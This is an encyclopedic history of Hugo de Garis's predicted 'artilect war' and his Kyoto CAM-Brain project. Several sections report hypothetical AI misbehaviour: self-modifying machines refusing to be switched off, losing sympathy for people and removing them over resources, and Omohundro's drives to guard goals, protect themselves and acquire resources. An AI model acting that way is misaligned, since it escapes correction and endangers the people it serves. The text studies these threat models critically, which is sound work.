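# Hugo de Garis's warnings of an artilect war, 1989–2005

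## The first statement of the argument, 1989–1990

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence. He trained in theoretical physics, left it for AI, and took his doctorate in Brussels in 1992. For roughly a decade after that, he tried to evolve large artificial neural networks on special hardware, chiefly in the CAM-Brain project in Kyoto. He also argued that machines far more intelligent than any human were coming, and that people would split over whether to build them. He called the machines "artilects", those who want to build them "Cosmists", and those who would stop the builders "Terrans". He later predicted that the split would end in a war that killed billions.

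The forecast goes back to two short papers. *What If AI Succeeds?* appeared in AI Magazine in June 1989. De Garis wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* in May 1989, and the Revue Internationale de Philosophie published it in 1990. He did not start work in Kyoto until 1993, so his warning came before his brain building. In a 2001 draft of his book *The Artilect War*, he introduced himself as a builder of artificial brains who was also "a social critic with a political and ethical conscience".

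### Neural networks, genetic algorithms and Good's machine

An artificial neural network is a web of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number, called a weight, adds up the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure gives the network many examples and adjusts the weights until the answers are right, so nobody has to write rules for a task such as recognising a face. Researchers had largely dropped such networks in the 1970s, but many took them up again in the mid-1980s under the name connectionism. De Garis called this a revolution. Not everyone in AI had joined it. The issue of *AI Magazine* that carried his article (Vol. 10 No. 2, 1989) also had two articles on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists.

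De Garis came to specialise in genetic algorithms, which de Garis and Korkin (2001) describe in *An artificial brain* as "simulated Darwinian evolution". The programmer starts with random designs and a rule for scoring them. The computer scores every design, copies the best ones with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle many times. Good designs accumulate even if nobody understands why they work. The programmer chooses the scoring rule, and the designs cannot change it.

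The idea of a machine that surpasses its makers was older than the revival of either technique. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, gave talks on it in 1962 and developed them into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one by the end of the century.

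The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He complained that Good recognized the runaway but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". De Garis had pursued some of them four years before Vinge. The subtitle of his 1990 paper uses Good's phrase, "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", though he did not list Good among his references.

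### Two forecasts and an analogy

In AI Magazine, de Garis predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones. He expected AI researchers, whom he called "intelligists", to need two generations to learn how to use that capacity in brainlike ways. Separating the two forecasts is sensible, because artificial neurons can't do anything intelligent until someone knows how to connect and train them. He concluded that the main political question of the twenty-first century would probably be who or what is to be the dominant species on Earth. He also set out rival political and technological scenarios and called for a world conference on the "artilect debate".

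Good had asked for something similar in 1970. He proposed an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980 (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The word "artilect" was new, however. World Wide Words, a site on the English language, describes it as a blend of "artificial intellect" that de Garis "apparently" coined. By the time of that entry, people were applying it to any device that learns on its own. De Garis also used it loosely in the 1990 paper, at one point for a machine that can think and elsewhere for a machine whose intelligence is, in the limit, orders of magnitude above ours.

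That paper is also looser about dates and numbers. In the abstract, de Garis predicted brain-like computers with "millions if not billions" of artificial neurons within one to two generations, but in the text he put the number of neurons in the human brain at about a trillion. (The usual figure today is about 86 billion.) By his own count, a machine with a billion artificial neurons would have a thousandth as many as a brain. He gave little evidence that others shared his expectations. He wrote that a growing number of AI specialists took the artilect seriously, and cited three works: a book from 1974, a paper by David Waltz of the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines, and his own article in AI Magazine. He cited only Waltz and himself for the claim that unease was spreading among these specialists. Such thin evidence was common, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*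 (2023), a history of the field, describes most thought about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative.

De Garis explained the disquiet by comparing connectionists to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that just after the announcement that the uranium atom could split, very few physicists thought hard about life in a nuclear age or about a war that might kill billions. He feared that connectionists were also rushing ahead with the engineering and leaving the consequences for later. He slightly understated the physicists' foresight. Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and within a year of the announcement he and Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about a bomb. Their foresight did not prevent the arms race, though, which makes the precedent grimmer for de Garis's purpose. He also pointed out that the comparison breaks down because an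 atomic bomb is "totally stupid", so its owners control it, and nobody could say that of an artilect.

### The Darwinian artilect

The central argument of the 1990 paper starts with hardware. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres per second and electronic signals at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster. The paper also argues that genes fix the human brain's architecture in advance. This is too strong, since brains rewire themselves as they learn, but people cannot add a second brain. An artilect could add components without any obvious limit. It could also experiment on itself by changing a part and keeping the change if the result was better. It might discover new principles of "intelligence theory" and rebuild itself around them. A smarter machine would redesign itself better and faster, so progress could reach a take-off point, after which humans would seem to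 artilects as mice seem to humans.

The argument up to this point is Good's, but de Garis then dropped Good's condition about docility. He accepted that engineers would build machines that were truly intelligent and still obeyed every order, but he did not call them artilects. He worried about the machine clever enough to search out new structures and behaviours for itself, which he named the "Darwinian artilect". The paper therefore sets obedient machines aside by definition and does not refute the view that AI will stay obedient. De Garis left the question of whether people would build a Darwinian artilect for the political half of the paper. The definition also leaves a gap in his forecast, because he estimated that electronic brains were one to two generations away but gave no date for the first one that rewrites itself.

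De Garis considered how such a machine would judge whether a change to itself was an improvement. He reasoned that any machine, however intelligent, is a finite physical object, so its capacity to judge its own workings must be limited. At the top of its design there will be "givens", structures that steer everything below them and that nothing higher assesses. The machine can test a change to its eyesight or its arithmetic against those givens, but it has nothing against which to test a change to the givens themselves. A genetic algorithm avoids this difficulty because the programmer stands outside the process and holds the scoring rule fixed. Natural evolution has no programmer, and its only standard is survival. De Garis thought it "just possible" that artilects would have to adopt that standard too.

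A survival test is meaningful only if the things being tested can die, and de Garis thought an artilect might be as immortal as a cancer cell. If an artilect built a modified offspring and judged the experiment a failure, the offspring, itself fully autonomous, might not agree to let its parent switch it off. Each experiment would then add another immortal consumer of scarce resources. De Garis saw three possible solutions. Artilects could ration their experiments and stagnate. They could accept replacement by newer versions, which amounts to reproduction and death. Or they could leave for the rest of the cosmos in search of more resources.

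De Garis thought scarcity could also lead artilects to kill people. He regarded morality as a physical product of biological evolution, and thought a machine's "moral circuits" would be just as open to change as any others. After enough changes, artilects might feel no sympathy for people. If materials on Earth ran short, they might decide to reduce demand by removing the inferior species that consumed the most. De Garis compared this to the way people kill mosquitoes and cattle without a qualm. He argued that nobody could rule it out, because understanding a change to an artilect's brain would take a greater intellect than any human has, but he did not say that it would happen.

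The obvious remedy was to build in rules at the start, and the best-known were Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. In order of priority, they require a robot to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself. De Garis thought the laws useless for a machine that makes random changes to itself, since the changes could remove them. Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, rejected them for a different reason in *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), written for the newsletter of the country's AI association. He argued that a machine has to decide what counts as a human being before it can avoid harming one, and it might decide that it is human itself, or that most people are not. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals,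 and that people would build the rivals.

### Would a machine keep its goals?

De Garis's objection is the most open to attack of these. His claim that the machine's moral circuits would drift depends on his description of Darwinian modification as "by its nature, random and chancy". But a few paragraphs earlier he described artilects discovering the principles of intelligence and redesigning themselves better with each round. A machine that does that is engineering its changes, and presumably has some idea what each one will do before making it. His argument therefore requires the machine to have foresight in order to reach the take-off point, but to lack it when its morals change.

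The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put the opposing case in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Capable systems, he argued, will try to act approximately as a rational agent does in economics, and this will lead almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. Now let the agent consider swapping its present function U for another one, V. If it keeps U, its future self will choose whatever scores best on U. If it switches, its future self will choose whatever scores best on V. The agent has to make the decision now, with U, so it compares

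E[U | future acts chosen to maximise U] ≥ E[U | future acts chosen to maximise V].

Measured by U, making the switch can be no better than not making it. If a machine's goal is for people to flourish, that goal would lead the machine to refuse a change that removed the goal.

De Garis asked how a machine could judge a change to its topmost structures when nothing is above them, but he did not answer the question. The machine can use its current structures to judge the change before making it, so it does not need a higher level.

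The answer assumes that the agent has something like a single, settled utility function, that it can predict what a modification will do to that function, and that its skills and options are otherwise the same under U as under V. It also assumes that the outside world does not react to which goals the agent holds. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that will want to change their utility functions. One example would be an agent under blackmail, which could gain by making itself indifferent to the threat, as long as the blackmailer can see that it has done so.

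De Garis had a different sort of machine in mind, a vast network grown by trial and selection, whose values, if it has any, lie somewhere among billions of connections. Such a machine might be unable to find its goals, let alone protect them while it rewires everything else. He was also thinking of many machines. Even if each artilect tries to preserve its own goals, imperfect copying will produce variety, and the goals that lead to the most copying will spread through the population over time. Survival could therefore still become the standard without any individual machine adopting it.

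On balance, Omohundro's argument is more convincing for a machine at or beyond take-off, since it should be clever enough to check its own edits. The drift de Garis describes is more plausible earlier, when a system can alter itself but cannot yet predict the effects.

Goal preservation offers little reassurance anyway, because a machine would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. One that began with Turney's misreading of Asimov would try to keep it. Omohundro also expected capable systems to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. These two drives would lead artilects to compete with people for materials, the outcome de Garis was arguing toward, even if their moral circuits never changed.

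### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis expected the question of whether to ban artilects to become pressing 20 to 50 years after he wrote, between about 2009 and 2039. He doubted that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist by then. Without one, military powers would argue that they could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and the funding would continue until it was too late. This was his answer to the question of who would build a dangerous artilect, and it was not new. Muehlhauser quotes an author named Cade, who in 1966 expected nations to face a choice between handing control to superhuman machines and submitting to nations that already had.

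De Garis still held out some hope for a ban. He thought a world state with real powers was unlikely to emerge in time, but that a "skeleton world government" was conceivable within a generation. The artilect question alone was reason enough to set one up, he argued, and global telecommunications and a spreading world language made the idea less naive than it sounded. He did not explain whether such a government could hold back the military programmes he had just described. Vinge had no such hope. Even if every government were "in deadly fear" of superhuman machines, he wrote, work on them would continue, because each step of automation brings such a great advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else takes the step first.

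In the 1990 paper, de Garis then asked whether the ban, if it succeeded, should last forever. He wrote that some people would say humanity has the power to begin the next major phase of evolution and therefore a moral duty to do so, and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. He called these people Cosmists, because he expected mature artilects to lose interest in Earth and leave for the cosmos. He called those who wanted humans to remain dominant on Earth "Terras", or "Terrestrialists". The phrase "Terran politicians" also appears once in the paper, and by the time of his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) he had settled on the noun "Terrans", which he derived from the Latin *terra*, earth.

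Cosmists are unusual in wanting the artilect for its own sake, and they can concede that humanity may not survive it. Military planners, by contrast, want a better weapon. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was also promoting intelligent machines in the late 1980s, argued that a culture without them would eventually succumb to a plague or an asteroid. The Cosmist motive leaves little room for compromise with people who put survival first. Better safety engineering would not obviously help, since de Garis's Cosmists want artilects to be free to evolve as they wish.

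Earlier writers had stated most of the other parts of the argument. In 1863 Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, not among humans. Good came closer to de Garis's idea when he imagined an ultraintelligent machine having its "neo-Luddite" critics ridiculed and later imprisoned or executed, but there the machine does the persecuting. Muehlhauser's timeline, which he calls incomplete, runs from Butler to 1993 and omits de Garis. None of its entries treats a conflict among humans over whether to build the machine as the principal danger. Turney noticed the Cosmist sentiment and treated it as harmless. He wrote that some of us might welcome the machines as our evolutionary successors, but that even those people would want some control, because "the stepping stone should not be trampled by careless feet". He then considered methods of control, from threats of destruction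 to programmed love, and found a flaw in nearly all of them. Turney was concerned with how people in general can manage a machine, while de Garis worried that they may not want the same thing.

The least developed part of the paper is its account of how the quarrel would become a war. Writing in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, de Garis envisaged "a bitter ideological conflict" on "a planetary and military scale" and compared the factions to capitalists and communists. He did not describe a sequence of events or say who would hold the weapons. The comparison supports his prediction of bitterness better than his prediction of war, since the capitalist and communist blocs never fought each other directly.

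De Garis offered one way out of the conflict. Twenty-first-century space technology might make it feasible to ship whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences alone. But he thought Terran politicians might refuse, because the artilects could return and, with their superior intellects, would easily overcome any defences the Terrans had prepared. If that is right, Terrans could be safe at home only by permanently preventing anyone from building artilects anywhere.

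## Building an artificial brain in Kyoto, 1993–2001

De Garis joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute outside Kyoto, in 1993. He set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, when most neural networks had tens or hundreds. He called the work the CAM-Brain Project, after the cellular automata machines (CAMs) on which he planned to run it.

### LIZZY and the first design

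The idea came from de Garis's doctoral work, which he described in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996). He had evolved neural networks to control LIZZY, a simulated four-legged animal that could walk straight, turn left, turn right, peck at food and mate. Each behaviour had its own network, which set the angles of the legs from moment to moment. To switch behaviours, the program fed the outputs of one network into the inputs of the next. De Garis then evolved networks that detected the strength or frequency of a signal, and others that linked these detectors to behaviours. With these networks, LIZZY could approach prey and eat it, approach a mate, or turn and flee from a predator.

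Almost every network de Garis tried to evolve worked, which encouraged him to think about whole brains. But each new network slowed the simulated animal on his Macintosh, and he wanted a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours.

His long-term answer was evolvable hardware. Some chips contain thousands of small logic circuits, and a string of bits determines what each circuit does and how it connects to the others. In 1992, de Garis proposed that a genetic algorithm could treat this string as a chromosome, so that a machine would test and select circuits at electronic speed. The Krasnow Institute at George Mason University, where he gave talks, credited him with creating the field. In 1993 the field was still not developed enough for his purposes, so he started with cellular automata.

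A cellular automaton is a grid of simple cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At every tick, fixed rules give each cell a new state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. In de Garis's first design, the cells formed trails three cells wide, and growth signals moved down the middle of them. One rule turned a cell in state 1 into state 5 if its neighbours were in states 2, 2, 2 and 5, which moved a signal one square along. When a signal reached the end of a trail, it made the trail extend, turn or split. The sequence of signals was the chromosome, so a different sequence grew a different network.

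Some trails acted as axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, and others as dendrites, which carry signals to it. Where an axon ran into a dendrite, they formed a synapse. A signal weakened steadily as it travelled from the synapse to the neuron, so that distance served as a weight.

De Garis wrote the rules by hand and needed one for every way trails could collide. The number of rules discouraged him until he reduced it by confining the trails to a coarser grid. The two-dimensional version still took more than 11,000 rules, and he finished it in the summer of 1994. It worked on small tasks, but slowly. Evolving a network to produce a wave of a chosen frequency took a workstation a day.

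The trails also kept blocking one another in two dimensions, so a large brain needed three dimensions. De Garis expected the three-dimensional version to take about 150,000 rules. By April 1996 he had more than 160,000, or nearly four million counting the 24 ways to rotate each one. The group's special-purpose computer, MIT's CAM-8, used a lookup table with room for about 65,000 entries.

### How a CoDi module grows

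The group replaced this design with a much simpler one called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute". *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes CoDi's basic unit as a module, a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells with room for up to 1,152 neurons. Each cell is blank or acts as a neuron, an axon or a dendrite.

At the start, the program makes some cells neurons and leaves the rest blank. It also gives every cell a six-bit growth instruction, such as "grow straight", "turn left", "split into three" or "block growth". Each neuron then sends out dendrite and axon growth signals. A blank cell becomes a dendrite or an axon, depending on which signal it receives, and passes the signal on in the direction its instruction gives. Two branching trees spread out from every neuron until they fill the available space. In the first design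 the instructions travelled along the trails, whereas CoDi stores them in the cells.

Once growth stops, the module starts to process signals. Each signal is a single bit, 1 for a pulse and 0 for none. Dendrites collect pulses from up to five neighbours and pass them towards the neuron. The neuron adds some of its inputs to a running total, subtracts others, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. Axons distribute the pulse to up to five neighbours.

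A single bit carries very little information, so the team used a filter to turn strings of pulses into numbers. With a filter of 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, each pulse adds those five values to the output over five successive ticks, and overlapping values add up. Two pulses in a row give 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. An engineer could draw the wave that a module should produce and measure how far its output differed from it.

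The genetic algorithm needs a score for each module. In one early task, a module had to act as a timer by outputting 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. Each correct digit earned one point in the first block, three in the second and two in the third, for a maximum of 130. Starting from 24 random modules, the algorithm produced a perfect timer in about 150 generations.

Evolution would produce only the individual modules. Human "brain architects" would decide what each module should do and how to connect them, up to 32,768 in all. De Garis and Korkin's group planned to begin with systems of about ten modules, such as one that recognised handwritten letters, and work up to thousands. They estimated that specifying a module would take half an hour of thought, so four people could design a 32,000-module brain in two years.

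### The cost of evolving a module

In a large run, the genetic algorithm might test 60,000 candidates for one module. Each test could update all 13,824 cells 1,000 times, so the total is

60,000 × 13,824 × 1,000 ≈ 829 billion cell updates.

At the CAM-8's 200 million updates a second, evolving one module takes 69 minutes, so a simple brain of 10,000 modules would take about 500 days. The CAM-8 was also too slow to run the finished brain. It could update each module 1.4 times a second, and the team thought a robot needed between 500 and 2,000 updates a second.

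ATR therefore commissioned the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) from Michael Korkin's company Genobyte in Boulder, Colorado. Its 72 programmable chips, with 192 cells each, had exactly enough cells for one module, and the machine updated all 13,824 at once. De Garis and colleagues gave its speed as 150 billion updates a second and said that it would evolve a module in "about a second". At that speed, the 829 billion updates would take about 5.5 seconds. The one-second figure fits a smaller run, with 100 candidates in each of 100 generations, which needs about 138 billion updates. But De Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001), in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, reported that a run of this size took "a few seconds" on the real hardware.

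The difference hardly mattered for evolution, since the machine could evolve all 32,768 modules in about 50 hours, at 5.5 seconds each. It mattered more for controlling a robot, because the CBM ran a brain by loading its modules one after another into the same circuits, so a bigger brain ran more slowly. At 150 billion updates a second, each cell in a 10,000-module brain would be updated about 1,100 times a second, comfortably within the team's range. The rate would fall to about 330 with 32,768 modules, below the team's minimum.

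### Targets and results

The original target was a billion neurons. By December 1998 the team expected at most 40 million, though it said a billion was "still reachable if we really want". In November 1999, *CoDi Technique*, by Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, gave the machine's limit as 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons. At that size, each cell would be updated fewer than 150 times a second.

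These later figures were capacities, not counts of working neurons. Each is the number of modules the memory could hold multiplied by the largest number of neurons that fit in one. The CBM was a machine for building brains rather than a brain itself, but according to the press report *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, Guinness listed it as the world's most complex artificial brain in its 2001 book of records.

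Delivery of the CBM also slipped. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a 1997 talk, de Garis expected the machine, a robot kitten and a 10,000-module brain design to be ready by the end of that year. A notice reposted as *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* changed the machine's delivery date to the summer of 1998. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a later talk, he promised delivery in the first quarter of 1999. Genobyte delivered the machine in May 1999, about a year and a half after the first date. Such delays are ordinary for experimental hardware, and the machine did eventually work.

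The evolved modules were a greater disappointment. Six months after delivery, Buller and colleagues described two, both evolved in software simulations. Volunteers in Gdańsk had run some of these simulations on their home computers. One module converted the frequency of incoming pulses into a delay. The other was a one-bit memory that a burst of pulses could switch on or off, and it passed all 32 tests that had not been used during its evolution.

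Buller and colleagues expected critics to ask why anyone should be enthusiastic about their work, when networks trained by backpropagation already read handwriting and drove cars. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. They replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane also compared badly with a train. But the Wrights' aeroplane had flown, while the CAM-Brain team had yet to build the equivalent, a system of many evolved modules doing something useful together. Backpropagation, not CoDi, later became the basis of modern AI.

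The team intended the robot kitten, Robokoneko (from the Japanese words for robot, child and cat), to provide that demonstration. The plan called for a life-sized body about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and touch sensors. De Garis and colleagues admitted that they chose a kitten partly to attract media attention, and with it funding after 2001. When he visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in January 1999, de Garis told Bashor that he would have succeeded if the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour (Bashor, 1999, *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*).

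Evolving movements on a physical robot would have been far too slow, so the team used a commercial program to simulate the kitten's body. Using it lost some of the speed that ATR had bought the CBM for, and the team called it a "necessary evil".

Robokoneko seems to have got no further than the simulation. Korkin showed a reporter a virtual cat that, after several thousand generations of evolution, walked, jumped and pranced on his laptop screen. The reporter wrote that its behaviour had evolved in the CBM's neural network, but Korkin himself explained that "we treat the sequence of these motor actions" as a chromosome. If he meant this literally, the genetic algorithm had evolved a fixed series of movements, and no artificial brain was controlling the cat.

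Frustrated with Japan's culture, de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. Starlab bought a CBM for about half a million dollars. He described what happened next in a 2002 statement, which the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The first building had poor air conditioning, and its power often failed when someone turned the machine on. The CBM worked properly after the laboratory moved, but by then Starlab's chief executive had not paid for it in full. The machine's designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001 without paying the rest.

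De Garis had seen the machine run for only about a month. He said it really did evolve modules in a few seconds, which he called "breath taking". Of the four CBMs in existence, he thought the three in Japan and Europe were probably unused. He was bitter towards both men, so his account of who was to blame is one-sided. His account is better evidence of what the project had achieved, because he had every reason to mention a working brain and did not. He wrote that artificial brains "could have happened in 2001/2002" and would now have to wait for a second machine.

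No full CAM-Brain ever controlled a robot. In 2001, both *Early experiments* and its companion, De Garis, Buller and colleagues' *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, still described multi-module brains as something to build later, once individual modules evolved well enough.

De Garis blamed the bankruptcy, but money alone would probably not have been enough. His team had already conceded that one-bit signals, which it adopted to fit the chips, might limit what modules could evolve to do. The networks in his doctoral work had used eight to ten bits. The team also had no design for the brain itself, which it expected to be its biggest challenge. In 1996 de Garis did not know whether to evolve modules separately or together. His approach was "first build the tool, and then play with it", but he had only about a month to use it at Starlab.

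### Building what nobody understands

De Garis expected evolution to succeed with brains too complicated for anyone to design because it had what he called "complexity independence". A circuit's complexity does not matter as long as the genetic algorithm's scores keep rising. He thought that most twenty-first-century technologies would depend on this principle, since molecular engineering would produce systems with a trillion trillion parts.

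His group's favourite example was a line detector. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines moving at particular angles. The Kyoto team evolved a module to fire more often when a line swept across a 12 × 12 grid than when 12 random points lit up at each tick. Over 90 ticks, one module produced 35 more pulses for the line than for the random points. De Garis and colleagues wrote, "Of course, we have no idea how the circuit does what it does." They considered this the great strength of the method, which offered "superior engineering, but inferior science".

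The engineering is less sound than they suggested. The test compared a moving line only with random noise, so a module that responded to any orderly pattern could have passed. Because a score reflects only the situations tested, an engineer who does not know how the circuit works would need more tests to tell whether a module responds specifically to moving lines.

The engineering added to the fear of artilects because complexity independence lets builders make a mind without understanding it. They then lose some chance of foreseeing what it will do, and a machine could become far more intelligent than its makers while they had no way to predict its behaviour. De Garis had argued in 1990 that humans could not foresee the effects of changes to an artilect's brain, and in Kyoto he could not explain even circuits with at most about a thousand neurons.

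The principle holds only if the scores keep rising, however, and nothing guarantees that they will. Someone also has to write the scoring rule. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from his Starlab years, identifies this as the CBM's main limitation, since the user must specify the right output for each input, and nobody can do that for a skill such as dealing with other people. CAM-Brain relied on complexity independence only for small modules, and left the wiring of the whole brain, where the complexity would be greatest, to human architects.

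A system can be impossible to understand and still be easy to control. CAM-Brain modules could not change their own scoring rule, and the team had not yet evolved any that learned from experience. The CBM's designer had stopped the Brussels machine over the internet. Builders of a Darwinian artilect, which would rewrite itself without being scored from outside, would have to give up that control. Nothing in the Kyoto project required this. De Garis said during the Starlab period that real AI was "still many decades away".

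At the end of the 1996 paper, de Garis moved within a few sentences from a 100,000-neuron network to asteroid-sized computers with 10<sup>40</sup> components. He repeated his forecast about "species dominance", an issue he now expected to dominate global politics late in the twenty-first century. He wrote that the middle-term prospects of brain building were exciting but the long-term ones were "terrifying", and he offered to email his essay on the question to any reader who asked.

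## From possible conflict to predicted war, 1997–2001

In his 1990 paper, de Garis wrote that hostilities between humans and artilects "cannot be excluded" and sketched a military conflict between the two human camps, without saying how likely it was. By 1999 he was predicting that a war over artilects would almost certainly kill billions of people before 2100. He spread this forecast through newspapers, television and his own website while still working on the CAM-Brain Project.

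### How the forecast hardened

The web page de Garis kept in early 1997 did not mention a war. Leitl (1997) copied it to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. De Garis wrote that "deep down (and in the long term)" he was a Cosmist, and that Cosmism would dominate the global politics of the twenty-first century. Much of the page was an appeal for funding. He wanted Japan to fund a brain-building project with 2,000 scientists and engineers, and he thought the United States would spend heavily only if it saw a threat to its security. He pointed out that his group was already working with Chinese researchers, and argued that the Americans therefore could not let China get too far ahead. He added that playing on such rivalries "only accelerates the rise of Cosmism".

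But he was soon predicting violence. In February 1998, CNN reported from Davos that de Garis was "going so far as saying there will be major warfare" between the two groups. The reporter did not take him entirely seriously, and joked that his machine was camera shy. Three years later, Molloy (2001) was still making fun of the report in *ROBOT: Swiss Hysteria*. In September 1999, den Otter (1999), in *Artilects & stuff*, quoted a more specific prediction from de Garis, that a war "killing billions of people" was "almost inevitable before the end of the 21st century".

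De Garis did not mention a war between humans in his article for university readers in Times Higher Education, which ends with godlike brains that "may decide to exterminate us". The article has no date, but he probably wrote it in late 1999. It places him in Kyoto until February 2000 and treats 2000 as still to come, and its figures of 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons match those his colleagues gave that November. He therefore seems to have written it within months of calling the war almost inevitable. The article is short, and he may just have run out of room.

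By the end of 1999, de Garis's team in Kyoto had evolved only small modules for simple tasks, so its results can't explain his growing confidence.

### The campaign

The Krasnow Institute's *Dr. Hugo de Garis*, a 1999 seminar biography, credits him with "hundreds of international media reports" on his brain building. World Wide Words' *Artilect* quotes two British newspapers from late 1999, the Independent on asteroid-sized artilects and the Daily Telegraph on the two factions. Colvin (2000), in *AI*, reposted a January 2000 article from Melbourne's The Age. De Garis told the newspaper that he expected to have a trillion-neuron brain by about 2011, and that people would by then be debating whether to go further.

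In Zurich on 22 March 2000, de Garis debated Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University. According to an early Wikipedia article, *Hugo de Garis*, his website announced that de Garis, the Cosmist, had fired the first shot in a "Gigadeath Artilect War" at Warwick, the Terran. When Warwick said he was against building artilects, de Garis felt "a shiver go up my spine". The disagreement reminded him of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, whose intellectual differences, he thought, had ended in the Russian civil war.

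Warwick was an odd choice of Terran because, although he called intelligent machines an "enormous threat", his remedy was to join them. Smith (2001), in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, reported that Warwick had already received a sensor implant in his arm and planned to connect another implant to his nervous system. Warwick envied the machines' memory and speed and asked, "Why can't I have a bit of that?"

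That spring de Garis also spent three weeks filming with the Discovery Channel for about ten minutes of screen time. The locations included a First World War cemetery at Ypres, the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and a bleak stretch of Spain. He hoped to reach several hundred million people. Bryan Moss copied de Garis's announcement of the film into a post titled *Hugo de Garis*. The film, which Moss saw on television, included human skulls, a nuclear explosion, and de Garis agreeing that he was "some sort of Frankenstein".

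De Garis predicted that people would kill one another over whether to build artilects, but television viewers sometimes remembered a war between people and machines. In January 2001, one viewer asked the Extropians list about a Discovery clip featuring de Garis, in which humanity might perish "in a conflict with the AI".

### The argument for war

De Garis gave his reasons in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, his essay of February 2001, beginning with the size of the stakes. He wrote that an artilect the size of an asteroid could flip 10<sup>55</sup> bits a second if every atom stored a bit and could flip it in a femtosecond (a thousandth of a trillionth of a second), compared with about 10<sup>16</sup> for a human brain. (His own count of the atoms gives 10<sup>51</sup>, but the difference does not affect his argument.) He admitted that speed and size do not guarantee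 intelligence.

An artilect might decide that people were pests, and could easily exterminate them. De Garis argued that Terrans will not accept that risk, so if the Cosmists insist on building artilects, the Terrans "in the limit" will try to exterminate the Cosmists. The Cosmists will expect this and prepare to defend themselves, which gives "all the makings of a major war". To estimate the deaths, he started from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century, in wars, purges and genocides. Extrapolating to late twenty-first-century weapons, he arrived at billions, or "gigadeaths".

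The most persuasive part of the argument is that each side's fear feeds the other's. Terrans could conclude, without hating anyone, that they must act before the first artilect exists, and Cosmists who see them preparing have a reason to arm. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling analysed a similar trap, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is most dangerous when striking first brings a large advantage, and de Garis does not consider in the essay whether it would.

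The argument is much weaker on why billions would die. Terrans who want to stop a few thousand engineers could arrest them, bomb their laboratories or cut off their supply of chips. A war kills billions only if heavily armed states fight on both sides. De Garis expected enormous economic and military pressure to build artilects, which might bring states in. But he supported this with a forecast that within 10 to 20 years the world would spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computing, several times the output of the world economy in 2001.

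The extrapolation from 200 million deaths also gives little support to his prediction. That figure covers a century of separate wars and massacres, but de Garis used it to predict the toll of one war. It is about 3 per cent of the world's population in 2000. The same share of 10 billion people would be roughly 330 million, so better weapons would have to account for most of the increase he predicted. But hydrogen bombs, the most powerful weapons of the twentieth century, added nothing to its war dead because nobody used them in war. Nuclear arsenals show that a war could kill on the scale de Garis feared, but not that a war over artilects is likely.

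De Garis also wrote that he could see "no way out" of the war. Yet he said he was raising the alarm so that humanity could "nip" the artilect in the bud if it chose, which implies that the war could be avoided.

### When would a Terran prefer war?

De Garis did not put numbers on the Terrans' decision. The following ones are invented, and serve only to show what the decision depends on. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive, and that a war would kill 5 billion of them and certainly prevent artilects. If the Cosmists go ahead instead, the artilects kill everyone with probability *p*. A Terran who counts only present lives expects 5 billion deaths from the war and 10*p* billion without it, and so prefers war only if

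10*p* > 5, or *p* > 1/2.

This Terran must think extermination more likely than not. De Garis claimed only that nobody could rule it out, which is a much weaker claim.

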